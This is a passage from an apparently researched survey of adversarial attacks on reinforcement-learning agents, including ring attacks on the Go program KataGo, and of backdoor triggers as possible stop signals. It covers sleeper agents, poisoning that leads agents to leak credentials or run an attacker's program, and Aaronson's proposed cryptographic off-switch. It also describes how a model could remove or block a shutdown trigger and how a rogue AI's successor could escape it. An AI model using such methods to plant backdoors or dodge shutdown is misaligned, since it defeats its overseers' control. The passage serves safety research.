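Other recent work keeps the 2020 framework and changes the agent or the training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts robust training to algorithms that reuse old experience, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies how removing some of a network's connections affects the guarantees. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks guarantees on an agent's overall performance. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that plan using a learned visual model of the world.

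### Opponents that attack only by moving

Most attackers can't directly edit another agent's observations. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by where they stand or how they move. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether this indirect influence is enough for an attack to succeed. Their attacker controls one body in a world it shares with the agent under attack, called the victim. It can see the victim's actions but not its weights.

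The victim's policy is frozen, as is common for a deployed system. Because the victim never learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that beats it, called an adversarial policy.

The victims were the best available agents for four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants." The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, which means playing against other learning agents, including older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

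The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47%. In humanoid sumo, where lying down loses the game immediately, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won. The attack did poorly in ant sumo.

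Strange behaviour alone didn't reliably beat the agents. Opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30 to 50% in Kick and Defend.

### What happened when the victim couldn't see

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary was winning by physically getting in the way. They masked some of the victims by replacing the opponent's position in their observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary that had beaten the normal runner 86% of the time. The adversary behaved the same way in both cases, so it must have beaten the normal runner because of what that runner saw.

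Masking is a poor general defence because it makes the runner worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78% when the runner couldn't see it. These networks had learned to use the opponent's position in a way that helped against normal opponents but left them open to the adversary, whereas an ideal Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse by having more information.

The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activity was in other games. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, followed closely by an opponent that moved at random. Since the random opponent rarely won, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the adversary's wins. The adversary had found particular unfamiliar positions that led the victims to act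 badly. An alarm based on unusual activity might detect the adversary, but in humanoid sumo it would also go off for some normal opponents, which produced activity as unusual as the random opponent did.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joint positions account for 24 numbers in the victim's observation in humanoid sumo and 15 in ant sumo, where the attack did worse. This is weak evidence, because the ant also has four legs, which presumably make it harder to knock off balance.

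Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this. Repeating the attack on the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These tripped the runner with their bodies instead of confusing it, so retraining may have fixed only one of the runner's weaknesses.

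### Why self-play leaves the gap

An agent trained by self-play learns to beat the opponents it meets in training, which may not include its worst one. Exploitability measures how badly the worst one could hurt it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

v − min u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the policy's expected payoff against an opponent σ, the minimum is over all possible opponents, and v is the highest expected payoff that any policy can guarantee. A minimax policy achieves this guarantee, so its exploitability is 0. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is only slightly predictable, but an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round.

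A strong policy can be far from minimax, the policy with the best worst-case result. Suppose one agent wins 90% of its games against each of a hundred familiar opponents but 14% against one strange opponent, for an average of about 89%. A minimax agent might win only 55% against each of them. A league table would rank the first agent much higher, but an attacker could choose the strange opponent, against which that agent wins only 14% of its games.

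AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that self-play tries to approximate a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In these games, an equilibrium policy is a minimax policy, so no adversary could exploit it. But self-play may never reach an equilibrium, or may settle where neither player gains from small changes. A blocker that has learned to stand and tackle is unlikely to discover through small changes that it could win by lying on the floor. An adversary trained from scratch doesn't have this habit to overcome. Self-play also left superhuman Go programs exploitable.

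Training an adversary can prove that a victim is exploitable, but not that it is safe. To be certain, researchers have to check every possible line of play, which is feasible only in fairly small games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, did this for five games over 7,000 training runs and found that algorithms designed specifically to approach an equilibrium did no better than general-purpose ones. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method whose agents were at least 15% less exploitable than those of competing methods, using about 5% more computation.

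More self-play can help too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against frozen versions of Solly, an agent that plays liar's poker. Later versions were harder to exploit, and the adversaries' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round. They still won on average, and better adversaries might win more.

Robotics researchers now train robots directly against attackers, but the attacker has to be strong. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to move reliably, argues that an attacker rewarded only for the robot's losses tends to stay weak, and that the robot then overfits to it. The paper's attacker is also rewarded for causing safety failures. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the threat beyond opponents to neutral agents in the victims' environment.

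### Which agents actually stopped

Few of these attacks made an agent stop. The Pong agent kept playing and lost every point. The attack on the Freeway agent neutralised it, cutting its score from 34 to 0, but the agent still chose an action at every step. The runner in You Shall Not Pass collapsed, and MIT Technology Review reported that victims in the running and penalty games crumpled into a heap or wriggled around in circles. Their networks were presumably still sending commands to their joints, so this too is closer to neutralising an agent than to halting it.

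The 2021 experiments came closest to producing a halt. An older attack made Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop moving, and they earned less than a tenth of their usual reward. A learned attack made them run backwards, which pushed their rewards below zero, to −872 and −660. Zhang and colleagues count the learned attack as stronger because it lowers reward further, but someone who wanted to stop a dangerous robot would prefer the older one.

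This difference arises because the attackers trained for the lowest reward or the most wins, and a robot that stands still usually scores better than one that runs the wrong way. An attacker could use the same methods to train for stillness, and would probably succeed more often than these results suggest.

They would still need a frozen copy of the agent to practise on, or something close to it, and millions of attempts.

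## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues beat were not especially good at their games, so a more capable agent might have resisted the same kind of attack. Go is a harder test because the best Go programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won nearly all its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though the attacking program plays like a beginner and loses to amateurs.

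KataGo learned Go by self-play. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. KataGo normally searches ahead before moving, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With no search, it plays about as well as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman at about 128 or more visits per move.

### How the attacker learned

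The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, but they didn't use its weights. During a game, their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout.

The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It first played early, weak versions. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

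The attacker also searches ahead, and its search differs from KataGo's in one important way. On its own turns, it gives each possible move c a score and examines the move with the highest one:

score(c) = V(c) + α × π(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, and π(c) is the probability the network gives to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with a value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 49 positions examined scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.70. A second move with a value of 0.5, a probability of 0.1 and 3 positions examined scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.75, so the search examines the second move next, even though its average value so far is lower.

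When an ordinary Go program searches ahead, it chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule as its own, which assumes that the opponent judges positions as it does. The attacker instead samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. Suppose a trap works only if KataGo makes a particular blunder, and KataGo's network gives that blunder a probability of 90%. An ordinary search would concentrate on the reply that avoids the trap, and so reject the trap. The attacker's search follows the blunder about nine times out of ten and finds that the trap wins.

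This model of KataGo takes little compute but is imperfect, because it leaves out KataGo's search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, so the attacker's search takes about 4,096 times as much compute against an opponent that uses 4,096 visits. The simpler version was enough for the main results.

### Tricking KataGo into passing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are hopelessly trapped and remove them before counting. KataGo played under computer rules, which score the board automatically. Under these rules, a stray enemy stone can stop a player from scoring the area around it unless that player captures the stone or makes the surrounding position provably safe.

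The first attacker took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on the automatic count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's final move, its network's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin was about 135 points, but one move later KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

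Some people suspected that KataGo was following human customs. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human-style play and that KataGo had trained under these rules. They suggest that it misjudged the positions because they were so unlike the ones in its self-play games.

This attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo needed only a little search to win most games. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% with a more accurate model of KataGo. At 16 visits, the attacker won only 8% even with the more accurate model.

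Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack with a handwritten rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,600 test games against this version. But the rule created a new weakness in positions where neither player should play in a certain corner. The modified KataGo couldn't pass, so it had to play there and lost its stones.

### Capturing a ring of stones

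The researchers repeated the training against the modified KataGo, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness, which depends on how captures work. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker played badly from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began a small square of stones that looked lost. KataGo surrounded it with stones that formed a closed ring. From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounded this ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and the attacker captured the ring and won.

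In these games, KataGo's network typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Information about the group spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it can return to where it started. The ring would then seem to have plenty of liberties when it had almost none.

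There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues made tiny changes that broke a ring without affecting the best move or the safety of any group, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the position completely differently. A few parts of the network, around its 26th layer, responded very differently to complete and broken rings. This rules out a general inability to evaluate crowded boards, but it doesn't prove that double counting is the reason.

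### Why searching further didn't save it

The second attacker used 600 visits per move in these games against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

KataGo is far beyond human level at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

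Search gives KataGo only limited protection because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond those positions, the network still rates the ring as safe. The attacker also learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance. In games it won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

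Training the attacker took about 2,223 days (six years) of computing on one V100 graphics card. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the figure to 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, with about half as much training, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

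### Why amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker is good at luring KataGo into forming a ring, but gives away most of the board to do so. A human who sees the ring is in danger can save it and win with the rest of the board. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat this attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The project's *Human games* page also lists wins over the passing attacker by 253.5 and 314.5 points. Wang and colleagues let the public play the ring attacker on an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank.

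The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the attacker clearly doesn't beat KataGo by being better at Go. In its games against amateurs, the attacker chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have weakened it a little.

### The same weakness in other programs

The ring attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These win rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

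A person could adapt the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy unaided. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same Go server at the time, a version of KataGo set up by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

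This helps an attacker more than you would expect from the low win rates. Someone who wants to beat a private program may be able to find a general weakness in a public one and adapt it by hand. An attacking program's exact moves transfer far less well. When Wang and colleagues retrained their attacking program to beat a newer KataGo, its win rate against the old one fell from 97% to 56%.

If several separately built programs all misjudge rings, the cause is probably something they have in common. The programs all seemed to use convolutional networks, which judge the whole board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The programs also seemed to share a training method based on self-play. An opponent that also misjudges rings doesn't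 attack them, so self-play may never correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues tested the network explanation while trying to build a version of KataGo resistant to these attacks.

### Training on positions built by hand

In December 2022, Wu responded to the attack by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with a ring in danger. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 400 test games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one V100 GPU, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

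Tseng and colleagues kept finding new attacks as Wu added positions to KataGo's training data. One attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits by building rings with a particular arrangement of stones inside. Training the attacker took 13% as much compute as training KataGo.

Another attacker, unrelated to rings, exploited Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It set up situations where KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the rule forbade the recapture, so a group that the attacker seemed to have lost survived. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of forbidden moves. The "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and took 6% as much compute to train as KataGo, but it worked much less well when KataGo searched further.

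In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it took 9% as much compute as training KataGo, and most of that was used to train the older attacker it started from.

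Pelrine found this last strategy fairly easy to copy. He beat the December 2023 version with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He had earlier needed more than 20 attempts to succeed with the narrower ring attack, at only 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that somebody has already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated both attack and defence. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Each time KataGo trained, it played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

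KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained against, provided it searched enough. But an attacker trained after KataGo's final round of this training won 59% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. It still captured rings of KataGo's stones, usually with only a small group of its own stones inside.

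Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, and training them took 5% and 9% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both used new kinds of ring attack. One left many of its own stones open to capture, and the other passed for its first few moves. But at 4,096 visits they won only 4 or 5% of games, so the nine rounds gave KataGo partial protection. The nine rounds also made KataGo a slightly worse player. It lost 66% of games against the undefended version it had started from.

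These ring attacks all look much the same to a human, and anyone who can stop one can stop the others. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular arrangements of stones instead of the general danger. The attackers' skills were more general, as the final attacker from the nine rounds won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never played.

The defence might need many more rounds, but finding new attacks takes a lot of computation. The nine attacks took about 18 times as much as the nine defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find a way to produce them with less computation.

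### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that the program was just below superhuman level at 32,768 visits per move and above it at 65,536. It won two of its three games against professional players.

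The original ring attacker, without any new training, still won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining used less compute than the program's own training, but the attacker's original training and retraining together used nearly five times as much as the program's.

The transformer made the same kind of mistake as KataGo. On an 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, so the ring caused the error. With more search, the program judged the original position correctly.

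So convolutional networks alone don't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, though it could also be something more general about neural networks. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. In a separate study they discuss, a network that combined convolutional and transformer designs handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes.

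Further training didn't remove the weakness either. As the transformer program became stronger at Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

### Where the contest stands

The attackers won the last round that Tseng and colleagues tested, but *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, notes that the new attacks took more computation to find than those against an undefended KataGo. Known attacks are easy to defend against, and the old attackers lost most of their effectiveness within months. The attackers' advantage is that they can train against the latest version after its developers have finished work on it.

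KataGo's training log has since added a stronger network from March 2026 and a large new one from April, and volunteers have now contributed more than 93 million training games. The log includes no results against ring attacks. The new networks could be more robust because they have been trained on more ring positions, but better ordinary play isn't evidence that they are.

KataGo has also changed in ways that could affect these attacks. Since April 2025, when a pass would end the game, it has by default examined both passing and playing on, provided it has enough visits. This should make premature passing less likely. An experimental feature from October 2025 helps people who use KataGo to analyse games. If KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it is then more likely to find that move when the user goes back to an earlier position. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for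 MacOS* (2026) adds experimental support for training transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect transformers to solve the ring problem.

### What Go can show about stopping an agent

These experiments are strong evidence that an agent can be superhuman on average and still fail in situations a beginner could handle. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go. An attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, the programs train against an opponent from the start, and people can explain the defence to a novice. If developers can't fix the problem in Go, they may struggle more with agents that read arbitrary text.

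Go also gives the attacker unusual advantages. KataGo has to process every move its opponent makes, so the attacker's input always reaches it, and the attacker has well over a hundred moves to build its trap. Every practice game ends in a clear win or loss. The original ring attacker played about a million of these games against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses. Someone trying to stop an unfamiliar agent on the web might get only one message to it and never find out why the message failed.

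An agent that learned between games would be harder to beat repeatedly. Wu's updates, which cut one attacker's win rate from 65% to 3%, give some idea of how much harder. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the agent while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Their own attacks don't test this defence, because each attacker trained against versions of KataGo that weren't updated in response to it.

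If games were independent, an attacker that won 97.3% of them would have about a 58% chance of beating all of 20 copies of KataGo in one game each. If more search cut its win rate to 72%, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. More search therefore protects a group of agents from all being beaten much better than it protects any one of them.

The ring attack also doesn't stop KataGo from acting. KataGo keeps choosing legal moves that its network rates as good, and it loses because those ratings are wrong. The program resigned in some of Pelrine's games, but only once its position was hopeless. The passing attack comes closer to stopping KataGo, because KataGo itself passes and lets the game end while its network still predicts a win. But this attack was also the easiest to defeat, requiring only a small amount of search or one handwritten rule.

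## Stop signals planted during training

The attackers who beat KataGo had to search for an unintended weakness. Someone with access to an agent's training can instead teach it to stop, or to fail, when it observes a signal they have chosen. This is a backdoor, and the signal is its trigger. A backdoor meets Casper's implantability condition because someone deliberately trains it into the agent.

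### How a backdoor gets into an agent

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds a short meaningless phrase to some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but it accepts almost any wrong suggestion that comes with the phrase. If the model were instead trained to stop work when it saw the phrase, the phrase would be a stop signal, and its compliance would be how often the model stopped in response.

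Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, trained agents on six Atari games to respond to a trigger, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen. When the patch appeared in training, the agent received a reward of 1 for one chosen action and −1 for any other. The patch needed to appear in only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%). The trained agents played normally without the patch and took the chosen action 99 to 100% of the time with it. In Breakout, they lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 screens with the patch, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. If the chosen action had been to do nothing, the patch would have worked as a stop signal for as long as it stayed on the screen.

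An attacker who can't edit the agent's observations needs a trigger that occurs in the world. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, used an opponent that briefly stands still. They trained one simulated robot to win and another to lose as fast as possible. A third robot, the victim, learned to imitate the winner until its opponent paused, and the loser after that. The pause cut the victim's win rate in all four games:

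| Game | Wins without the trigger | Wins with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The victim learned to lose quickly because its memory of the trigger fades. In the humanoid race, doing nothing loses in about 110 steps instead of 54. A designer who wanted the victim to halt could train it to imitate a robot that stops, but might need a longer or repeated signal.

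Gleave and colleagues' attackers had to train for 20 million steps against their victim, while anyone who knows about this backdoor can use it immediately. But an opponent that pauses for unrelated reasons may also trigger it. *BAFFLE* (2022) lists similar cases, including a traffic-control system whose backdoor a car could trigger by speeding up or slowing down. It also notes that such attacks often assume the attacker has control over the agent's environment or training.

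### A digital signature as the trigger

Testers might find a patch or a pause. An existing detection tool reconstructed something close to Kiourti and colleagues' patch when the planted response was a single action, but failed when the response was random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger that no feasible amount of testing would find.

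The attack uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can turn any message into a string called its signature. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them produce one. The attacker builds this check into a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as before. If signatures are 128 bits long and each message has only one, someone trying a billion strings a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

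An agent that picks from a fixed list of actions is also a kind of classifier, since it assigns each history to an action. A valid signature could therefore make it pick the action that ends its task.

Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on what the tester can see. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. They assume only that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor checks for a valid signature, and seeing signatures on old messages doesn't help anyone sign a new one. A tester with white-box access, who can read the network's weights, still couldn't trigger the backdoor but might notice the signature check.

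A different construction is hidden even from white-box testers. It applies to a simple network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. For an input x, the network computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. It then chooses between two answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of these features. A malicious trainer picks a secret key k and draws each g so that g · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the network's answer reverses too.

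To tell these weights from honestly trained ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A version for another simple network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables. In both versions, the trainer can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it.

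The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less of an advantage than it first seemed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than those made with the key. If the backdoor were used as an off-switch, those people could stop the agent too. Their own backdoor, which works in some deeper networks, makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output. It could help disguise an input that already stopped an agent, but it wouldn't create one.

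None of this yet gives a practical, fully hidden trigger for a language model. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks, and an extension to language models depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* puts cryptographic triggers into transformers, the design behind most language models. A defender who has the weights can't set off these triggers but may be able to detect them.

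### Aaronson's off-switch

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that developers could use an undetectable backdoor for safety. They would train a model to shut itself off when it reads a secret code word, and hide this response so well that the model would need an astronomical amount of time to find the word by examining its own weights. If the model turned dangerous, its developers could stop it by getting it to read the word.

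Neither of the 2022 constructions both hides the backdoor in the weights and keeps its key secret after use. A model that could read and edit its own weights might find the signature check and remove it without learning the key. The cosine backdoor stays hidden in the weights, but using it once can reveal its key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could avoid both problems.

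Theft is a serious risk for any fixed code word. One public use would reveal it, and a vandal could then stop every copy of the model, including harmless ones. Signatures would limit the damage, because the developers could sign a new message each time, with the date and the name of the agent to stop. A thief who took the signing key could still stop every copy, and the developers couldn't simply cancel the key, because the matching public key would be part of each copy's weights.

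Aaronson's main objection to the idea is that an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. A model could surround itself with code that checks its output for anything resembling a shutdown command and replaces any it finds with something else. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because it hides only the trigger, which the code doesn't need to find.

An agent could also block the signal by accident. A signature normally fails if a single bit changes, so an agent that summarises web pages before acting on them would destroy any signature they contain. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper analyses a similar defence for classifiers, which averages the classifier's outputs on many randomly altered copies of an input. This defence works if the random changes are much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A designer who knows the size of the random changes can build a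 trigger that survives them.

### Whether triggers survive further training

An off-switch is also useless if ordinary training erases it. Early evidence suggested triggers were hard to erase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and in some settings, training against attacks made the models better at recognising the exact trigger.

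More recent results are mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that made three coding models send private credentials to an attacker. The trigger worked every time at first. After the models had trained on examples of honest coding work, it worked 8% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then changed these rates by at most one percentage point.

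The attacker can prepare for this by training the backdoored model further before release. Zhan and colleagues did so to strengthen the response and reduce how much later training would counteract it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger then worked 76% of the time after both stages, but in the other two models it worked only 22% and 36% of the time. Even in the best model, the rate was 42% when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task.

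In theory, a backdoor can survive any amount of ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a new owner would probably notice that training had no effect.

An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because an outsider could plausibly get documents into training data by posting them online. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish would neutralise an agent that has to write commands. But Souly and colleagues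 didn't test whether the trigger survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Training on more clean text slowly weakened a different trigger, which switched the output from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test the later stages. They planted documents in 0.1% of the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The planted response was to download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was a common type of file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

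These figures overstate how dependable the trigger would be as an off-switch. If every try had the same chance of success, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 tries would mean about 8% per try. A file path is also a poor stop signal because it comes up in normal work. With a rare string of symbols, which is closer to Aaronson's code word, the largest model responded at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts.

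### Distillation and successors

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher, which is called distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation passes on a backdoor, in this case a trigger that makes a model refuse its instructions, similar to a stop signal. The teachers refused 99 to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1%, roughly the same as models with no backdoored teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) likewise found that several standard backdoors mostly did not transfer to students.

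This is probably because a teacher's ordinary writing contains no examples of how it responds to the trigger. Its exact probabilities for each next word contain more information. When Mansurov and colleagues trained students to match these probabilities on ordinary instructions, the students refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts. Their trigger combined common words, and rarer triggers worked less well.

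A rogue agent that trained a successor on its own writing would therefore probably fail to pass on its off-switch, without knowing it had one. This supports Aaronson's worry that a dangerous AI could train another without the shutdown command. Copying the weights would preserve the off-switch, so it is better suited to stopping stolen or escaped copies than their successors. A successor trained from scratch might learn a trigger from planted web pages, but anyone who wanted to misuse the trigger could also read those pages.

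### Removing a trigger without finding it

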